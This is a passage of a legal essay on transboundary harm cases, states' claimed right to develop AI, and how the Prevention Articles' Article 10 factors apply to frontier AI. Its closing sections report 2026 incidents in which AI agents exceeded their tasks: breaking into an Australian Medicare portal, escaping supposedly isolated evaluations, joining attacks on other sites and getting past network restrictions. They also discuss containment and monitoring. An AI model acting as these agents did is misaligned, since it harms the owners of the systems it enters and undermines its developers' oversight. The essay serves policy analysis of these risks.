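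Tennessee Copper's lawyers stressed the harm an injunction would do. The companies had invested millions of dollars, thriving towns had grown up around the works, and thousands of people had bought homes there. The lawyers also argued that Georgia had let all this happen without complaint, and that money could compensate any injured landowner.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, gave these arguments little weight. If the dispute had been between two private parties, he thought, the Court might well have hesitated to stop the works and left the landowners to sue for damages. But a state has an interest in all the land and air within its territory, whoever owns them, and a court should not lightly require it to accept money instead. The Court had "not quite the same freedom to balance the harm" as in a private suit. Georgia could decide whether pursuing the claim would do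 its citizens more harm than good, and people outside Georgia had to accept the disaster that might result for them.

Holmes reasoned that when the American states joined the Union, they gave up the ability to stop a neighbour's nuisance by force but did not agree to put up with whatever the neighbour did, so lawsuits replaced force. The argument carries over fairly well to independent states, because the UN Charter also forbids them to invade a country to shut down a dangerous plant. But unlike the Union, the Charter gives them no court that can always hear their claim.

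The opinion leaves some room for balancing. Holmes allowed for the considerations that courts of equity always take into account, and he gave the companies time to finish equipment that might stop the fumes. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Georgia should win but objected to giving it special treatment. He thought a state should get an injunction only on evidence that would entitle a private person to one.

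The companies' later history looks more like a compromise than Holmes's language suggests. Tennessee Copper agreed with Georgia to pay compensation every year, as the arbitrators note in the Trans-Lex text. The other company, Ducktown, made no such agreement. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court found that Ducktown's furnaces still emitted too much sulphur and barred it from operating except on terms the Court would specify. The Court reasoned that Ducktown could probably operate without serious danger of immediate injury to Georgia if it released less sulphur.

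The U.S. Supreme Court's *The State of Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1915) barred Ducktown from releasing more than 45 per cent of the sulphur in its ore, and from releasing more than 20 tons a day from 10 April to 1 October or 40 tons a day during the rest of the year. The Court's 1916 decree, *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co*, raised the daily limits to 25 and 50 tons and required daily records of the sulphur. The Court's *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co. et al* (1938) lifted all the earlier orders except those on costs.

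Georgia therefore had the right to insist on a complete stop but ended up with limits, records and money from one company. The court's refusal to balance the two sides' interests probably helped Georgia most by giving it bargaining power. A company has more reason to install expensive equipment if it expects an injunction than if it expects a court to weigh the jobs it provides against damage to trees.

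### Power stations and pulp mills

In *Lake Lanoux* (1957), France stood to gain hydroelectricity. The lake lies in the French Pyrenees, and its water flows naturally into a river that crosses into Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. France planned to divert the water to another valley to drive turbines and return an equal quantity to the river through a tunnel, upstream of the Spanish users. Spain argued that an 1866 treaty required France to get its agreement first.

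The tribunal found no such requirement and ruled for France. It held that an upstream state must consider all the interests at stake, try to satisfy them as far as its own aims allow, and show a real concern to reconcile them. France had done this, and its offer to replace the water left Spain with almost no loss to weigh. The International Water Law Project's *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* records the settlement that followed, which required the French electricity company to return as much water as it diverted.

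Two remarks in the award suggest that the tribunal might have been less accommodating to France if Spain had argued that the works would pollute the river or alter the water's chemistry or temperature, or had clearly claimed that they created an abnormal risk. Spain did neither. The tribunal did not decide what would follow if an affected state proved an abnormal risk, so *Lake Lanoux* is weak support for a state that wants to take one.

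The International Court of Justice's *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project ICJ Judgment* (1997) arose from a 1977 agreement between Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build a system of locks on the Danube. Köböl-Benda's *Gabcikovo Nagymaros Project Case Judgment 25 Years On* describes the project's main purpose as generating hydroelectricity. Hungary later abandoned its part, fearing for its groundwater and wetlands. Czechoslovakia went ahead with an alternative on its own territory and diverted most of the Danube's flow.

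The Court found both countries in breach, Hungary for abandoning the works and Czechoslovakia for operating its diversion. The judges spoke of a need to reconcile economic development with protection of the environment, but left Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the project, to negotiate how to do so. They suggested that each side could drop its financial claims against the other as part of a settlement. The power plant at Gabčíkovo kept running, and Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros.

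Judge Christopher Weeramantry discussed the weighing more openly in a separate opinion (International Court of Justice, 1997). If environmental harm had been the only consideration, he wrote, Hungary's arguments "could well have proved conclusive". But the scheme was important to Slovakia's development, so the Court had to balance environmental and developmental considerations evenly. He thought sustainable development allowed the Court to do this because it was a binding principle, whereas the majority had called it a concept. On his account, a large enough benefit can defeat an environmental objection that would otherwise succeed. He was not writing for the Court, however, and the case concerned a project to which Hungary had originally agreed.

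Hungary had also pleaded necessity, an excuse that lets a state break an obligation when it must do so to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The Court accepted that the environment could be such an interest but found the dangers too uncertain. It added that a distant danger may still count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Few catastrophic risks would meet that test, but it applies to a state trying to escape its own treaty obligations. The duty of prevention requires much less certainty.

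The Court returned to balancing in *Pulp Mills* (2010), where Argentina complained that a large mill in Uruguay polluted the river between them. It called the balance between economic development and environmental protection the essence of sustainable development. The Court read the river treaty as requiring both states to balance use of the water against protection of the river, but gave no method for doing so. It found that Uruguay had failed to inform and notify Argentina properly, but did not find that the mill had caused unlawful pollution, and it let the mill stay open.

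The arbitrators in *Kishenganga* (2013) came closest to quantifying the balance between one state's gain and another's loss. India was building a 330-megawatt hydroelectric plant that would divert water from a river before it reached Pakistan. The diversion would reduce the power from a larger Pakistani plant downstream and damage the river's ecology. The arbitrators held that the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 allowed India to divert the water but required it to keep some flowing in the river.

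The arbitrators set the minimum flow at 9 cubic metres per second. They thought environmental caution alone might have led to a minimum of about 12, but they also wanted India to have at least half of the average flow in the driest months. They declined to take a precautionary approach that would override India's treaty right to divert water, because they did not see themselves as policymakers. Either country could seek to revisit the figure seven years after the diversion began. In April 2025 India announced that it was holding the treaty in abeyance, so it is unclear how such a review would work.

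*Kishenganga* is the best example of a tribunal allowing a measurable environmental loss in one state so that another could have more electricity. The tribunal based that tradeoff on a treaty in which both states had agreed to divide the rivers, whereas an affected state without a treaty has not agreed to any such arrangement.

### Balances that governments negotiated

Governments can agree on terms that no court would impose. For decades, potash mines in French Alsace dumped waste salt into the Rhine, which saved them the cost of disposing of it elsewhere. Downstream, the salt damaged Dutch horticulture and made drinking water harder to treat. In the 1976 Rhine chlorides convention, France promised to inject brine underground and so cut the discharge, in stages, by an annual average of 60 kilograms of chloride per second.

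The first stage was to cost 132 million French francs. The Netherlands agreed to pay 34 per cent, France and West Germany 30 per cent each, and Switzerland 6 per cent. The Netherlands, which suffered most from the salt, therefore paid more than France, whose mines produced it. This suited the Dutch, who cared more about getting cleaner water than about who should pay in principle, but it fits poorly with the polluter-pays principle behind factor (d).

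The payments did not bring quick results. People in Alsace opposed the injection of brine, and the convention entered into force only in 1985. A 1991 protocol replaced the injection plan with storing salt on land when the river was already too salty. In 2004 a tribunal settling the accounts between France and the Netherlands held that the polluter-pays principle was not part of general international law. The Rhine agreement is good evidence that affected states sometimes pay for their own protection, but because the Netherlands consented, it is poor evidence that they must.

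Japan decided to release treated water from the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant without obtaining its neighbours' consent. More than a million tonnes had accumulated in tanks on the site. Releasing it would free space for dismantling the reactors and end the need for more tanks. The treatment removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. China objected strongly, several Pacific island governments asked for a delay, and fishing communities in the region feared losing sales.

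Japan considered several ways to dispose of treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant before choosing in 2021 to release it into the sea. It limited the tritium concentration to 1,500 becquerels per litre, one-fortieth of its own regulatory limit, and the total tritium released to 22 trillion becquerels a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that sets nuclear safety standards, reviewed the plan at Japan's request. In July 2023 it found the plan consistent with those standards and expected a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. Japan began the release in August 2023.

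The agency did not compare Japan's benefit with its neighbours' loss. International radiation standards require someone to show that an activity does more good than harm, and the agency left that judgement to the Japanese government. It stressed that its report neither recommended nor endorsed the release. Outside experts therefore checked the size of the risk, and Japan alone decided whether the benefit justified it. Article 9(3) of the Prevention Articles would divide these tasks the same way if consultations failed.

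China banned all Japanese seafood when the release began. In September 2024 the two countries agreed on wider monitoring that let Chinese experts take their own samples. China reopened its market to most Japanese regions in mid-2025 but suspended imports again that November, amid a quarrel over Taiwan, and the suspension was still in place at the start of 2026. Independent sampling helped for a while, but it could not settle a dispute that was no longer mainly about radiation. The release is due to take about thirty years and is still at an early stage in 2026.

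### How far the pattern extends

In most of these disputes the activity continued, and the affected state got limits, monitoring, replacement water or money. In one exception, cited by the *Trail Smelter* arbitrators, New Jersey persuaded the US Supreme Court to stop New York City from dumping waste at sea, where it spoiled the coastal waters near New Jersey's bathing resorts. The Court gave the city a reasonable time to stop.

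The pattern may partly reflect which disputes reach a tribunal. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate over the Trail smelter after they had settled the early damage, and they asked the arbitrators, among other things, what measures the smelter should adopt. Governments open to compromise are more likely to submit to arbitration, and they tend to ask questions that a compromise can answer. Tribunals don't rule on activities so dangerous that no government would license them. A series of rulings permitting smelters and dams therefore doesn't show that the law would usually permit whatever a state finds profitable.

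Within this sample, one state's gain rarely justified a serious loss to another. Baden could not use its citizens' interests to excuse a breach. The Trail smelter had to prevent all compensable damage, and France had to replace the water Spain would lose. Japan could proceed partly because reviewers expected almost no harm. *Kishenganga* and Weeramantry's opinion support giving economic benefits more weight, but India had a treaty right and Hungary had agreed to the locks. Neither gives much support to a state that wants to impose a grave danger on others without their agreement.

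The losses were also unusually easy to manage. Crops, timber and river flow can be measured, and money can replace much of their value. Even at Trail, compensation was incomplete because the arbitrators left out lost trade and the injury to American sovereignty. But nobody doubted that the valley would survive a bad season, so decision-makers could learn from mistakes. The Trail arbitrators tested their controls for nearly three years, and the Supreme Court loosened Ducktown's limits after a year.

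Most of these methods do not work for a catastrophic risk. A trial period is useless if the first failure kills millions of people, and compensation means little if that failure also destroys the government that would pay or the people who would receive it. The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, which nobody can supply for a catastrophe that has not happened. Since the 2025 climate opinion, the duty of prevention no longer depends on that kind of proof. Nuclear plants near borders are a closer comparison, because they combine a small probability with a very large loss.

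None of these decisions settles whether a state may risk the lives of people abroad for a large economic gain, because no affected state brought that claim. The closest is the Swiss shooting range case, where the judges accepted a remaining danger only after Aargau had planned improvements, and the activity threatened a few people at a time.

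## Is there a right to develop AI?

In *Kishenganga*, India could divert the river largely because a treaty entitled it to. No treaty gives any state a right to develop AI, so a government that claims one must base it on something other than a treaty. Whether the right exists also depends on what the government means by a right.

### Liberties, claims and immunities

Early in the twentieth century, the American legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld distinguished several things that lawyers call rights. *The Dormancy, Rise and Decline of Fundamental Liberties of States* (Neff, 2015) applies part of his scheme to states. A state has a liberty to do something if it owes nobody a duty to refrain. It has a claim if others owe it a duty, either to help or not to interfere. It has an immunity if others lack the legal power to take its freedom away, for example by adopting a new rule.

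Suppose Brazil wants to train a frontier model. If it has a liberty to do so, it breaks no rule by starting, but the United States may still refuse to sell it the chips it needs. If it has a claim to the chips, the United States must supply them or at least not block the sale. If it has an immunity, it may continue even after most other governments agree to a worldwide ban.

Neff stresses that a liberty and an obligation exclude each other. A state that owes its neighbours a duty to prevent some harm has no liberty to neglect that duty. A liberty to develop AI therefore doesn't cover development that breaches the no-harm rule, and a government can't cite the liberty to excuse such a breach.

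### The Lotus presumption

The best authority for a liberty to develop AI is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, which WorldCourts reproduces. A French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer for involuntary manslaughter. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law authorising the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, agreed with Turkey by its president's casting vote. It reasoned that international law comes from the consent of states, so "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed".

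Under the presumption, a state that objects to another state's AI development has to identify a rule that restricts it. If Australia objected to a training run in the United States, for example, the United States wouldn't have to find a rule permitting it. No general rule prohibits frontier AI, so states are free to develop it within the limits of the no-harm rule.

The same judgment also contains an opposing presumption. The judges wrote that the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is that it may not exercise power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. A private company's AI agent does not exercise state power, so this restriction has little to do with most commercial AI. EJIL: Talk! raises a harder case, in which a government's defensive AI carries out an operation against another state without its operators' knowledge. If that counted as an exercise of power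 abroad, the government would need a rule to permit it.

Under *Lotus*, other states are also free to withhold their help. If the United States may build frontier AI because no rule forbids it, it may refuse to export chips for the same reason, unless a trade agreement requires it to export them. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice found that American economic measures against Nicaragua, including a trade embargo, did not breach the customary rule against intervention. This makes it hard to argue that customary law forbids chip controls. A country does have a claim against violent obstruction, because the UN Charter generally forbids other states from bombing its data centres.

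Lawyers disagree about how much legal approval an act has when no rule prohibits it. In 2010 the Court advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law, because no rule prohibited it. Simma (2010), in *Declaration of Judge Simma*, accepted the result but called the reasoning an "old, tired view of international law". He thought an act that is not prohibited could be anything from "tolerated" to "permissible" to "desirable", and that a tolerated act is merely "not illegal". Peters (2011), in *Does Kosovo Lie in the Lotus-Land of Freedom?*, also found the result right but the method not fully satisfactory.

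Kolb (2025) discusses the *Lotus* principle partly in terms of weak and strong permissions. A weak permission exists when no rule prohibits an act, while a strong one comes from a rule that grants the freedom to act. States have given frontier AI only a weak permission, since they have adopted no rule that approves it at every level of danger.

A weak permission does not give a state immunity from new rules. Nineteenth-century writers listed fundamental liberties of states, and Neff takes "fundamental" to mean that ordinary rules could not override them. He finds little support for this idea in what governments do. They did not rely on such liberties even when they repudiated treaties. He does not think *Lotus* supports the idea either. That seems right, because the judges described what a state may do before a rule restricts it and did not exempt any freedom from new rules.

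A government that sees leadership in AI as a matter of survival might appeal to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that nobody had a right to stop a state from doing whatever its preservation required. But his theory gives rivals the same freedom. China would be free to sabotage a system that the United States was free to build because it thought the system essential to its survival.

### Natural resources and development

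Newly independent states wanted a firmer claim to their natural resources than the absence of a prohibition, because foreign companies still controlled much of their oil and minerals, often under colonial concessions. In 1962 the UN General Assembly declared in resolution 1803 that peoples and nations have a right to permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. In 2005 the International Court of Justice treated this principle as customary law in a dispute between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.

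Permanent sovereignty over natural resources gives a state the liberty to exploit its resources and a claim that other states not take them. It covers several inputs to AI, such as the gas that powers a data centre, the water that cools it and the minerals in its chips. It doesn't cover engineers' skills, trained models or data, which are not natural resources. Owning an input also doesn't settle what a state may do with the output. Canada's sovereignty over its ore gave it no right to send smelter fumes into Washington State, and Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration pairs the right to exploit resources with a duty to prevent harm beyond the state's borders.

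The Declaration on the Right to Development, which the General Assembly adopted in 1986, looks more promising because it is about progress in general. Article 1 calls development an inalienable human right of every person and all peoples. Article 2 gives states both a right and a duty to make development policies that improve the well-being of their whole population. Article 3 requires states to cooperate to remove obstacles to development, so a country that wants help with AI could base a claim on it.

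The claim is weak in law because the declaration does not bind states or specify which state owes what to whom. It passed by 146 votes to one, with eight abstentions. The United States, which now hosts much of the frontier AI industry, cast the only vote against. It later joined a consensus reaffirming the right at a 1993 conference in Vienna, but that text was not binding either.

The declaration also gives the right mainly to people rather than states, so Australians endangered by an American AI system hold it as much as the Americans who profit from that system. Nor can a government assume that the right supports every project it calls development. Under the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, where the right is binding, the African Commission found that Kenya had violated it by evicting the Endorois people from their land to create a game reserve.

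### The right to benefit from science

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. China is a party to the treaty. The United States, which hosts more frontier AI development than any other country, signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so the United States is not bound by Article 15.

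The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, set out its interpretation in *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020). A general comment is authoritative but does not bind the parties. The Committee divides the right into freedoms, such as researchers' freedom to choose their aims and methods, and entitlements, such as access to the benefits without discrimination. People hold both, and their governments owe the corresponding duties. For example, if the United Kingdom restricted British researchers' work, it would owe them a justification. But it couldn't claim their right as its own in a dispute with France. It could only argue that France was asking it to violate that right.

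The argument would often fail, because the Committee allows restrictions. A state must set them out in law, use them to promote the general welfare, and choose the least restrictive means that would work. A restriction's burdens must not outweigh its benefits. The Committee accepts limits on applications of science when those limits keep products safe, but it demands a strict justification for limits on the content of research.

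Frontier AI involves both research and application. Releasing a model to the public is an application, so a government should find it fairly easy to justify requiring a safety test first. A ban on publishing work about training methods would restrict research. A large training run is harder to classify because it is partly an experiment, but the resulting system can cause damage during testing, before release. That makes the run more like an experiment with a live virus than a scientific paper, and laboratories that handle viruses accept a good deal of regulation.

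On risk, the Committee relies on the precautionary principle, which it applies to actions that may lead to unacceptable harm. It counts harm to people or the environment as unacceptable on any of four grounds:

- It threatens human life or health.
- It is serious and effectively irreversible.
- It is inequitable to present or future generations.
- Somebody imposes it without adequate consideration of the human rights of the people it affects.

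A catastrophe from AI would meet the first two tests, and might meet the fourth if foreign governments had no say. Unlike the Rio Declaration, the Committee's version of precaution doesn't require measures to be cost-effective. But the Committee adds that precaution should not prevent scientific progress, and that in controversial cases society should decide by public deliberation whether the risks are acceptable. It doesn't specify which society, and a thorough debate in the United States about an American model would still leave out people in other countries who bear the risk.

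In the general comment, the Committee expected AI to bring "enormous gains in productivity and efficiency", along with unemployment and discrimination. It concluded that new technologies of this kind "need global regulations" because fragmented national rules would leave gaps. It also asked rich states to help poor ones build scientific capacity, and to regulate the multinational companies they control. In 2020 its main example of a transnational danger from AI was autonomous weapons, so it did not consider a general-purpose system that escapes control.

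People's right to benefit from a technology can conflict with their right to be protected from its harms. EJIL: Talk!'s *Is there a Right to be Protected from the Adverse Effects* compares the problem to fossil fuels, which remain essential to some developing countries while damaging the climate for everyone. The post finds a basis for protection in Article 15 as a whole, though it notes that the Committee never spells one out. It proposes mainly procedural protection, under which people should have information, a real public debate, and a review of whether policymakers dealt adequately with the risk. Like consultation under Article 9 of the Prevention Articles, this gives those at risk a hearing but doesn't determine how much risk they must accept.

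### What governments claim

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI development in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed resolution 78/265 in March. It encourages safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, asks governments to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and calls on states not to use systems that pose undue risks to human rights. China proposed resolution 78/311, which followed in July and concentrates on helping developing countries build their own capacity. Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only civilian AI. They show wide agreement that poorer countries should share in the technology, but they do not declare that a state may build it whatever the risk.

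China has come closest to asserting a right. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' progress. In Hohfeld's terms this is a claim against obstruction, and it reads like a reply to American controls on chip exports. The initiative also says that AI should remain under human control and supports testing systems according to their risk.

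China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for shared infrastructure and help for the Global South, and treats safety as a joint task. In the same month, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement that links AI governance to national sovereignty and the right to development, and calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of that governance. These political demands have not become customary international law, since states that can restrict chip exports continue to do so.

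The United States government opposes international control of AI. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the Stimson Center. At the UN the following month, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the American position is that countries should keep control over their own AI policies.

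This was a change for the United States. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the country had declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration earlier in 2025, but that its officials had not then explicitly rejected global governance. Most other countries repeated their earlier positions.

The United States had not softened its position by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that AI governance "must be local" and warned governments against international efforts that would sacrifice "national self-determination". He accepted that some domestic regulation was necessary to earn public trust. India, the host, still wanted a common text. Common Dreams reported that India's information technology minister hoped more than 80 countries would endorse the summit's declaration.

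Kratsios in effect claims immunity for the United States, and he is partly right. A treaty on AI would not bind the United States unless it joined. The UN Security Council can bind states without their consent, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The United States might even be exempt from a future customary rule on AI if it objects persistently while the rule is forming. But an objection made in 2026 cannot undo the no-harm rule, which has bound the United States for decades. Kratsios also did not claim a right to endanger other countries. His government can reject a world regulator for AI and still owe those countries due diligence.

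In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced AI models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, reports the remark and argues that the major powers increasingly agree on a short list of extreme dangers. The commentary promotes a proposed global compact, so it may overstate the agreement, and it also notes that an American executive order of June 2026 rejected mandatory licensing. Still, two governments that planned to control who obtains advanced models could hardly argue that the freedom to spread them is unlimited.

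### Countries without frontier AI

Most states have no frontier developer, and some have good reason to distrust calls for restraint. Kratsios argued that focusing on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than most countries produce in a year.

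Restraint could make this advantage permanent. GCSP describes a proposal to give special scrutiny to models whose training takes at least roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations. Scrutiny alone would not stop anyone from training such a model. But if governments banned all new training runs above that threshold, companies that had already trained larger models could go on selling them, while no newcomer could train a rival. Turkey similarly complained that the Prevention Articles favoured established industries.

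Many of these countries are more worried about access. According to GCSP, India and much of the Global South judge AI governance by who can use frontier models and on what terms. Their concern has a basis in recent policy. Kratsios criticised the previous American administration's "diffusion framework", a set of export restrictions that he said had put India and other partners in a second tier. His own government's offer includes export finance and volunteers with technical skills. Parts of the offer are generous, but he presented it as something the United States chooses to do, so it does not show that developing countries have a claim to it.

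The same countries bear risk from systems they did not build. EJIL: Talk! cites a report that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026 and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Germany has the specialists to handle such an incident. A poorer country might take longer to notice one and would find it harder to repair a hospital network or a power grid.

Fairness gives these countries a strong argument for access to finished models, for help with building capacity, and against rules that restrict only newcomers. It is a weaker argument for taking fewer precautions, because an accident in one developing country could injure people in others that are just as poor. It also does little to support a state that already leads. Limits on American training runs would give other countries time to catch up, so the United States can't object that such limits would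 preserve its lead. It could object that they would delay benefits poor countries need, such as better medical care. That would be a real loss, but how serious it is depends on how large the benefits are and who receives them.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have recognised a right to a dangerous technology before, in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids the other parties to acquire them. To win those parties over, negotiators included Article IV, which provides that nothing in the treaty affects their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination".

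Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires parties to exercise their right to peaceful nuclear energy in conformity with Articles I and II, which prohibit the spread of nuclear weapons, and Article III adds international inspection. The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* explains that the treaty recognises the right as part of states' wider sovereignty and does not create it. On this reading, a secret programme, or one that makes weapons, falls outside the right. Article IV's second paragraph commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

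Under this wording, a state that gave up nuclear weapons could still have reactors. The wording also strengthened what had been a weak permission and added a claim to cooperation. It did not settle whether the right includes enriching uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material with the same centrifuges. Iran says that it does, and the United States has long denied that the treaty contains a specific right to enrich. States also still dispute the meaning of the "fullest possible exchange". Supplier states restrict exports of enrichment technology, which many developing countries regard as discrimination.

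The Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006, even though Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty calls the right to peaceful nuclear energy "inalienable". Joyner (2015) argues in *Fundamental Rights of States in International Law* that peaceful nuclear energy is a fundamental right of states, but gives it the same rank as ordinary rules of international law. Anastassov (2014) argues in *Sovereignty of states, peaceful nuclear energy and principles of international environmental law* that states can exercise the right only if they meet their other international obligations. Article IV also did not settle what a state with a dangerous reactor owes its neighbours. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, governments negotiated separate treaties on warning other states of accidents and on reactor safety.

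AI has no equivalent bargain. States have not accepted a general prohibition on dangerous systems or received a recognised right to develop AI in return. If they negotiated such a bargain, a clause on "peaceful AI" would probably cause the same dispute as uranium enrichment, and the dispute would be harder to resolve. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but a general-purpose model can help design both a vaccine and a pathogen, and no single measurement shows which it will be used for.

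### How much weight the right carries

These sources support a liberty to develop AI and a claim against forcible interference. They also support a claim to assistance for developing countries, which is politically strong but legally weak. None supports an immunity from the no-harm rule.

The liberty to develop AI is already one reason why affected states have no veto under the Prevention Articles. It also means that an affected state demanding a total halt has to show that a rule requires one. But if the state of origin cites its right again when the two sides weigh the Article 10 factors, it counts the same consideration twice. Factor (b) is the importance of the activity, and the same liberty covers a frivolous image generator and a system that designs cancer drugs, so the state of origin has to prove the system's benefits.

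A defender of the right might object that the duty of prevention depends partly on the balance, so nobody can know where the liberty ends until states have struck it. That is largely true above the minimum that due diligence sets, but it means that the liberty results from the weighing, so it can't also be a reason to favor one side. Affected states also have rights, including sovereignty over their territory, and their people have the same right to development as those of the state of origin.

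The sources on development and science may matter more to how governments share the gains and costs. Governments could count benefits to poorer countries as another circumstance under Article 10, and could expect a rich state of origin to pay for more of the precautions. A company's exports would not count as such a benefit merely because some customers live in poor countries. The state of origin would have to show that people there could afford the system and gain from it, and that their gain depended on taking the risk.

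## How do the Article 10 factors apply to frontier AI?

No states are known to have held consultations about AI under the Prevention Articles, so this section applies Article 10 to a hypothetical case. State A hosts a company that wants to train a model much better than any existing one at working on computers for long periods without supervision. State A's government is about to authorise the training run. State B, a rich country with no frontier developer, asks for consultations.

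The case is simpler than reality in one respect, because Article 6 assumes that A has a law under which it could refuse authorization. The United States rejected mandatory licensing of AI in June 2026, so an American government in A's position would first have to create that power.

B can't in good faith insist that A abandon the project. It makes four requests instead:

- **Containment:** the developer isolates the training environment from outside networks and monitors the model live.
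- **Notice:** A tells a named office in B within 72 hours if the model reaches systems there.
- **Outside testing:** independent evaluators test the model during the run and before the company's own staff start using it, and report to both governments.
- **Delay:** A postpones the run for six months while the developer strengthens its safeguards.

### Risk and prevention

Under factor (a), A would start with the harm so far, which is small. B would start with what happened to Australia.

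Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. It then took public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the data were aggregate, and the government believes the agent did not reach personal information.

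OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see the email for about a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company gave formal notice.

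B would cite this delay to support its request for notice. Article 12 of the Prevention Articles requires the states concerned to exchange information in a timely manner while an activity continues, and Article 17 requires the state of origin to report an emergency without delay. Both duties fall on governments, but Australia's notice came from a company. It is also unclear whether a quiet data breach counts as an emergency, so states have good reason to agree on a fixed deadline in advance.

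OpenAI had not released the agent to anyone when the breach occurred, so the restrictions built into its public products could not have protected Australia. B is exposed from the start of the run, so A can't put off B's concerns by promising to consult again before release.

Other incidents in 2026 followed the same pattern. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a cyber evaluation, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright, adds reports of attempted hacks of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and of more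 than 16,500 scans directed at the United Nations. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone.

A would answer that developers have learned from them. Infobae reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in an unplanned way. He said this monitoring let the company warn the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

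Going from 83 days to two is an improvement, although the two periods may not start from the same kind of event. But it also weakens A's position on containment and notice, because A could hardly call a measure impractical if a company adopted it within weeks. The new controls also haven't stopped every escape. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

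### From break-ins to catastrophe

A has a stronger reply on catastrophic risk. Copying health statistics does far less harm than killing people, and A could say B is using a minor breach to argue about a disaster that may never happen. B would have to show that the same behaviour gets more dangerous as models improve.

Some test results support B. The Next Web reported in September that the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. A would object that these were simulations without the normal safeguards. That objection is fair for a released product, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal also lacked the usual safeguards.

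A could also offer the developer's own danger thresholds as protection. OpenAI reserves the "Critical" level in its framework for capabilities that could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers with its cyber abilities restricted.

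OpenAI was candid about the danger, and restricting access may have been a reasonable response. B objects that the company set the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it, and decided what to do next. Companies can also change their commitments. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. These facts support outside testing more than a delay, because they cast doubt on the developer's judgement but are not evidence about this particular model.

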